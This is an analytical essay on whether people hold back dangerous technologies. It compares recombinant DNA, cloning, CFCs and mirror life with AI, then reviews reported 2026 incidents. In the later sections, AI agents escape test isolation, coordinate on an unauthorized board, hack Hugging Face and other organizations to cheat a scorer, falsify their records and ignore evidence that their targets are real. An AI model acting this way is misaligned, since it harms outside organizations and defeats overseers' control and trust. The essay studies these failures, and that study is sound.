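In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a course on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of her teachers, Robert Pollack, contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and insisted that the experiment stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that Berg saw no real danger at first but held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

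Two years later, other biologists had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and several groups were planning to combine DNA from many more species. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that the risk was only potential, since there was hardly any data. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to make such experiments possible and had a good deal to lose from a delay.

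Many scientists objected to the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that it was "universally observed". They are not neutral, because they had organized it, but later historians have generally agreed. In 1939, a single French team had wrecked Szilard's plan to keep nuclear research secret. The biologists had an easier task than Szilard because they were asking for only a short delay in part of a field, and anyone who broke the pause could hardly get credit for the result without publishing it.

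The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, which ranged from little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks, showers and bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

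The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976. Some experiments had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the institutes could enforce the rules because they paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. They relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience. By 1995, Berg and Singer still knew of no documented hazard to public health, and most of the work was unregulated.

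The pause may well have prevented nothing, but it shows that scientists can stop because of a suspicion. Their restraint is more impressive when compared with the record on germ weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the treaty banning those weapons came into effect a month after Asilomar. The biologists kept to a request in a journal, while the Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale.

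Their record was worse once there was money to be made. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques. Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and Yi notes that a university team in San Francisco broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin. Berg doubts that the method would work as well again. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he explains that the participants all wanted the research to continue and preferred to write the rules themselves. He expects a similar meeting to fail where people have commercial interests to protect or disagree deeply about values.

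### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned reproductive cloning, which means producing a baby with the same genes as an existing person, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggests that biology is no longer the main obstacle to cloning people, but no case of a cloned person has been confirmed.

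Grace finds it notable that countries have held back from cloning and genetic engineering without a binding worldwide agreement, even though she thinks these technologies would make them more competitive. That is doubtful for cloning, because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up, and a government that wants more talented scientists can train or recruit them sooner. Most infertile couples also have better options. So cloning is fairly weak evidence that people can resist a temptation.

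Scientists have found it harder to prevent the editing of human embryos. *Trust in Science* compares the early debate about CRISPR, a precise and fairly cheap method of editing genes, with the events before Asilomar. In both cases, private discussions led to a published call for a ban and then to a large conference. An international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

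In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had nevertheless tried to edit a gene in human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls had been born from those embryos, and a third child followed in 2019. The girls did not need this treatment, because doctors could already reliably prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans but had not alerted the public.

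Colleagues around the world condemned the experiment, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019, a Chinese court found that he and two collaborators had forged ethical approval documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then changed its criminal law to cover such experiments explicitly. A group of scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium. No further births of this kind have come to light.

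The norm did not stop the first person determined to break it, but the punishment gave others more reason not to try. Deterring later violations may be enough for gene editing, where the first violation harmed or endangered three children and went no further, but it would be useless for a technology where the first violation could kill millions of people.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but production for other uses continued. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

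Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut CFC production by half, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it originally covered.

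DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits on them in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making them. It had good scientific reasons to do so, but it also expected to sell the replacements, and a ban would hurt competitors that had none ready.

Compliance with the ban on CFCs has not been perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The scientists found the problem by sampling the air, so they did not need permission to inspect a factory.

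The ozone treaty is the strongest of these cases because people gave up chemicals they already used and profited from. It also depended on a replacement that worked nearly as well, so people could keep using refrigerators.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would reverse both. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally attack bacteria might not be able to infect it either.

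In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report with their reasons. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The scientists thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. They did not object to separate mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

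The warning has won wide support. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" about the danger, but adds that prevention is proving harder than one might think. In 2026, according to Holod, a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. Experts discussed the problem at a conference in Singapore in September. Measures such as refusing to fund such work, monitoring orders for unusual biochemical ingredients and restricting AI systems that could help are still mostly proposals.

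Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, so the danger is uncertain. British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules might help it evade immunity but could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The scientists calling for restraint are doing so before there has been an accident, as Berg did in 1974. Unlike him, they want to stop one line of work for good, or at least until there is convincing evidence that it is safe. Stopping is easier to accept now, while nobody can do the work and few careers depend on it, than it will be if a laboratory gets close.

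### Attempts to count the cases

A few researchers have tried to find out how common restraint is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody gave up a technology because of harm to others or ethical concerns, even though they could have expected to gain substantially from it. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones to study. This method can show that restraint happens but not how often, because nobody counted the temptations people gave in to.

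They have completed three case studies. The estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are very large:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper air to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to early experiments |
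| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

These figures measure the benefit to everyone, which is a poor guide to how tempted anyone was. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have captured the value of having COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier. It describes this uncertainty about who stood to gain as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

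The studies are more useful on how restraint worked. Social norms were powerful when people also had regulations to enforce. Early on, a few scientists could do much to encourage or prevent research. For example, after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers increased more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators leaned toward refusal because people would blame them for approving something that went wrong but would hardly notice if they blocked something good.

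Grace drew up a broader list of technologies that she guessed were valuable and that seemed to have advanced much more slowly because of worries about safety or ethics. It includes fracking, new recreational drugs and much medical research. One example is the strep A vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If she is right, people sometimes hold back far too much. She also argues that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. The delay came from neglect rather than restraint, but it is evidence that people don't always seize valuable opportunities quickly.

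Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller conceived of a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

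Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt weapons end up in footnotes, and because historians may assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is a good point, but his list mixes different kinds of cases. It includes the flying shuttle, which nobody held back; weavers failed to think of it for thousands of years. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view of gasoline cars as more masculine, though poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation. Maas describes the work as unfinished and concludes only that people should be somewhat less pessimistic.

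### How advanced AI compares

The table compares the cases on five features that seem to make restraint easier or harder. The entries are rough judgments, and the recombinant DNA entry describes the situation in 1974.

| Technology | Expected gain | Visibility of harm | Capable actors | Checking compliance | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | None yet | Many laboratories | Fairly easy, through publications and funding | Safer experiments |
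| Reproductive cloning | Small | High in animals | Some laboratories | Hard before a birth | Other fertility treatment |
| Gene-edited babies | Small so far | Low, and may take years to appear | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases |
| CFCs | Large | High after 1985 | A limited number of producers | Fairly easy, by sampling air | Good |
| Mirror life | Small | None until release | None yet | Uncertain | Mirror molecules |
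| Advanced AI | Very large | Partial | Few at the frontier | Hard | Partial |

The expected gain from AI is very large because a company can sell each improvement as it develops the technology. Maas points out that past projects were easier to abandon when success was distant and uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. Grace would answer that an AI likely to destroy its owner is worthless to him. She is right if the developer knows which system is that dangerous, but one who is unsure may see it only as the next product.

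Some of the harm from AI is visible, since AI agents have already broken out of a test and attacked a real company, but a more capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. The public could still be easier to persuade of the dangers of AI than of recombinant DNA, because the biologists had no accident to point to. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima years later, so a frightening but limited accident with AI might change opinion for a long time.

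Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make an agreement easier. This advantage may not last, because more organizations will probably be able to build a given system as methods spread and computing gets cheaper, even if the number building the most capable models does not grow.

Checking compliance with limits on AI looks difficult because, as AI Impacts observes, a data center that is training an AI may be hard to tell from one that is updating a search engine. But if powerful AI continues to need huge facilities and specialized chips, governments could track those. AI would then resemble nuclear power more than gene editing, which needs only an ordinary laboratory.

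Less powerful AI could substitute for superintelligence, as mirror molecules can for mirror life. A system that only designs drugs might deliver many of the medical benefits that Bostrom hopes for. But customers value a general system because it can do work that nobody planned for. A narrower system that writes software could also help build the general one. And it is unclear where AI developers would have to stop, whereas biologists can draw a fairly clear line at a mirror cell that reproduces.

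### Did people refrain only when little was at stake?

A skeptic could dismiss most of these cases by saying that nobody wanted the technology very much. That is roughly true of human cloning and, so far, of mirror life. CFCs were a business worth billions of dollars a year, but that figure exaggerates what producers had to give up. A company that earns $100 million a year from CFCs and could earn $90 million from a replacement would lose only $10 million a year under a ban. It might even gain if its competitors had no replacement.

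The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research gave up something valuable. Scientists had already seen its commercial possibilities in 1969, when a Stanford student proposed using bacteria to make human hormones. But the pause lasted only seven months, and some of the biologists broke the rules when the rewards were closer. Countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programs gave up something of great military value, though several could rely on an ally's weapons as a partial substitute.

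Another problem with the objection is that restraint can itself make a technology look unimportant, because fewer people work on it and it does not get cheaper or better. AI Impacts thinks this happened to nuclear power, whose construction costs had been falling until regulation and public opposition slowed building around 1970. Opponents of geoengineering argued that it was unproven while also preventing the experiments that might have proved it. Someone who judges the stakes afterwards will therefore tend to underestimate what people gave up.

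The skeptic's claim is too strong, but a narrower version holds. In none of these cases is it clear that people gave up, for decades, a large gain that they could have kept for themselves and could not have got any other way. Developers who refrained from building superintelligence might have to give up such a gain. In two of the cases where people gave up the most, nuclear power and vaccine trials, the decision was largely up to voters, regulators or ethics boards, who would not have received the profits.

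Even that kind of restraint may not be strict enough for AI. AI Impacts points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with how much people built, so a country that built half as many nuclear plants had roughly half the risk. Most governments that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but nine countries still have them. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, every country able to build one would have to hold back.

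## What AI developers have done with the safeguards they were expected to keep

A developer that goes ahead with a dangerous technology can still be careful with it. LeCun assumed that AI developers would be careful, as car makers are with brakes, and Pinker expected them to test a machine before giving it control. Other people made more specific predictions or set rules, which we can compare with what developers had done by December 2026.

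### Predictions and conduct

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a typical suggestion for handling a powerful AI, which was to keep it in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. In 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar, as the biologists had in 1975, and drew up a list of principles, one of which called for strict safety and control measures on AI designed to improve itself recursively.

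In December 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI published *WebGPT*, a paper about a model that looked up answers on the web. They thought the risk was very low because the model was weak, but wrote that developers should need more proof of safety before giving stronger models web access, even during training. In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, and said it had trained the agent to ask before taking any significant action.

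| Source | Prediction or rule | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | People might control machines by turning off the power at strategic moments | The switches worked, but OpenAI's staff decided against using one two weeks before an attack |
| Suggestion described by Yudkowsky, 2002 | Keep a powerful AI sealed off until it is known to be safe | Not followed; chatbots routinely search the web |
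| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Strictly control AI that improves itself | Partly followed; people supervise the work, but developers have no agreed test for when a model may help build the next |
| Pinker, 2019 | Engineers would test an AI before giving it control | Mostly held for public releases, though some of the tests harmed outsiders |
| LeCun, 2019 | Only very stupid people would leave out the safeguards | Held for most public products, but not for some internal tests |
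| LeCun, 2019 | Developers would keep a way to correct a system that misbehaved | Held so far |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Demand more proof of safety before stronger models get web access, even in training | Not met at OpenAI, where agents in training got access that nobody had given them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its agent would ask before significant actions | GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its permissions without asking, and OpenAI did not release it |

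Developers connected AI to the internet because a chatbot is more useful if it can look things up. OpenAI began letting a small group of users browse the web through ChatGPT in March 2023, less than four months after launching the chatbot. Few people now think of a search feature as reckless. The models of 2023 were too weak to do much harm with internet access, and developers kept the connection as models got stronger.

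Anthropic also made human approval optional in Claude Code, the coding agent it released in February 2025. Claude Code normally asks before it changes a file or runs a command, but a setting that Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions" turns these requests off. Someone who has already approved two hundred harmless requests that day will be tempted to use it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

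The most serious known failure happened during safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, so it could decide what safeguards they needed. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

They managed to reach both. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data.

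The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not built in that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

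OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27 and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, the security team opened an incident and fixed the faults it knew about. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by July 8 and began attacking Hugging Face on July 11.

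OpenAI recognized the problem only after another alert on July 19, eight days after the attack began and at least seven weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs. As with the shuttle's damaged seals, staff had seen the fault before it led to disaster.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, Hugging Face described the attacker as an AI system whose owner it could not identify, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

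The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a system belonging to a customer of another cloud company and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The harm to outsiders was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data, and OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

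The most important decision probably came before any of the alerts. OpenAI already had programs that monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the models in ChatGPT can make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test. Both figures come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitors with hindsight, so they may somewhat overstate how effective the safeguards would have been. Even so, they suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with safeguards it had but was not using.

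These monitors are close to the guard machine that LeCun proposed in 2019. His idea worked fairly well in the one place where such a machine was running, because Hugging Face first detected the attack with the help of AI. But when Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyze the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use a freely available model on its own computers instead. The agents that attacked it were running without these safeguards.

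Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the others' actions were "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused for approval. It carried on after a different agent posted "GO" on the board, although that agent had no authority to approve the action.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked, though only on a small scale. Investigators and monitors both rely on such records. OpenAI chose the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information, but the investigators say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. There was too much material for them to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

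### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

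Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 5,000 of them at random would have had about a four in five chance of finding nothing wrong. Spot checks were a poor way to catch the problem, but they were much of what Anthropic had been doing.

Claude did not have to break out, because the test environment had a working internet connection. This was a simple mistake, like the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet connection. Neither company checked this before the tests, and neither monitored the runs closely enough to notice the mistake.

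The three models involved responded differently when they came across evidence that their targets were real:

| Model | Harm | Response to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used a security company's stolen credentials | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
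| Unreleased research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic points out that the newest model behaved best, but it also warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment. The public library hosting the malicious software automatically removed it after about an hour.

Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account three days later. The two it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusion. Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, pressed the company about the delay. His office wrote in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic looked for the problem only after OpenAI's announcement, though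 it then found it within a day.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both. On the operational side, it admitted "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. On the alignment side, it said the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

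In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. This damages Pinker's argument more than the open connection does. Anyone can learn to check a connection, but Anthropic had tested its models for bad behavior, as Pinker expected developers to do, and the tests missed it. Anthropic has since added a test that puts a model in a similar situation. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth case of unauthorized access in September.

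### Other failures

Britain's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose. On August 4 it reported that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorized actions during its security tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, a figure Cross (2026) also gives in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. The rate was about one run in twelve, against one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. The tests were too different to compare strictly, but the British figure suggests that a low rate of trouble may depend heavily on agents having few opportunities to cause it.

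Axios reports that Meta, too, has said its models hacked real systems during tests before release. Google has also disclosed unauthorized access.

Nobody has a reliable count of all such failures. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is a poor measure of the danger, because a blocked command and a successful break-in can both count as incidents.

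On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the higher figure is correct, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the cases.

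Some safeguards also failed outside tests. Anthropic has filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on its contractors' roughly 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also tried to limit access to Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities. A few outsiders reportedly gained access on the day the company announced the limited release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They reportedly used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity work.

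### AI that helps to build its successor

Developers have not kept AI out of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tries to measure how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. It put the share at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervise even the work that Claude leads.

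Anthropic reported both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the index. It has reasons both to impress investors and to warn the public, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

The figure for code can mislead because writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and Claude makes it instantaneous. The other 60 percent still takes as long as before, so the researcher works 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time research takes, which includes deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August assessment of its own risks, which is consistent with this arithmetic. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was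 going twice as fast.

In a self-sustaining loop, each round of improvement would have to produce a next round at least as large, so a faster pace alone would not be enough. Suppose the first round makes research 50 percent faster, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 50, 25, 12.5 percentage points and so on, and research levels off at twice its original speed. If each round adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, the gains are 50, 60 and 72 points and keep growing. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier is compatible with either pattern.

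For now, the work also cannot sustain itself without people to repair it. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, and by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent. In February, it had discarded three days of training because a model was learning to game its rewards.

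But the people who slow this process down also check it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. A company that wants to move faster can hire more reviewers or let AI do more of the reviewing, and AI is probably cheaper. Business Standard notes that developers have no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to its own new models that advance the frontier.

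### Missing brakes or early aircraft

In these incidents, developers may have left out the precautions LeCun thought only fools would omit. Connor Martin, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". OpenAI had monitors it did not run, and its staff did not treat an alert as a reason to stop. Anthropic did not confirm that its test environment was closed. Neither company needed a scientific breakthrough to do better, so the difficulty of alignment cannot fully excuse them.

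OpenAI and Anthropic have a partial excuse for removing safeguards from their models, because a company that wants to know the most its model could do has to remove some of them. But testing a model without those safeguards requires a more secure test environment, and neither company made sure that its environment was secure enough.

The failures could also be like those of early aircraft, which LeCun thought engineers would naturally fix as they went along. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, welcomes the discovery of the weaknesses in controlled tests, before criminals could exploit them widely. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the tests involved, told the victims and published detailed accounts. OpenAI shelved the model that had led the attack and now requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training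 or evaluation. Anthropic now has a program that blocks attempts to escape its internal cyber tests as they happen. The harm was small compared with that of the Bravo test or leaded gasoline, and no system resisted when people decided to switch it off.

Like Wiener's operator, OpenAI therefore had a working switch, and it could have stopped its agents at any time by ending the tests if the right people had understood what was happening.

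The comparison with aircraft is weakest on this point. People know when a plane has crashed, but some of Anthropic's victims did not know about the incidents until the company told them. Independent investigators can also examine a plane crash without the airline's permission. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies by the time of the Hugging Face attack. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting such researchers in, but it was not required to do so.

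The missing precautions explain why the incidents happened, and the early-aircraft view explains why they have done limited damage so far. That view would be more convincing if the corrections had clearly worked. In August, OpenAI said that when staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On September 20, another agent in training escaped its controls and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. It is unclear whether the alert was among the most severe. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had become much quicker to notice a problem but was still slow to stop it.

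## Whether warnings have slowed AI development

People with enough foresight to avoid building a machine they could not control would presumably slow down when the experts building it warned that it was becoming dangerous. AI developers have heard such warnings since at least 2023, and by 2026 many of the warnings came from the developers themselves.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell, Bengio and Musk signed it. No leading company paused, and within four months Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI.

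In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year, but it did not propose a figure. It also suggested that an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the largest projects.

The models of 2023 were too weak to be very dangerous, so ignoring the letter probably did little direct harm. But a pause then would have let companies practice stopping together and checking on one another while little was at stake.

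In October 2025, the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Weeks later, Microsoft set up a team to pursue what it called "humanist superintelligence", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports. At about the same time, OpenAI said that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without robust ways to control it. Both companies accepted that the danger was real, but took it as a reason to build superintelligence carefully.

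### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development so that safeguards could keep up, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to start slowing down.

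Amodei signed, and so did the most senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They have a good deal of influence over how fast their companies move, but they said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. That is a practical reason to sign, because in the two-company game neither company could safely hold back alone.

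On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Altman and Musk supported the essay. Demis Hassabis, cofounder of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

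Politicians in Washington were less receptive to the warnings. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the warnings were running into "political intransigence", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But President Trump opposed regulation, and said late that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

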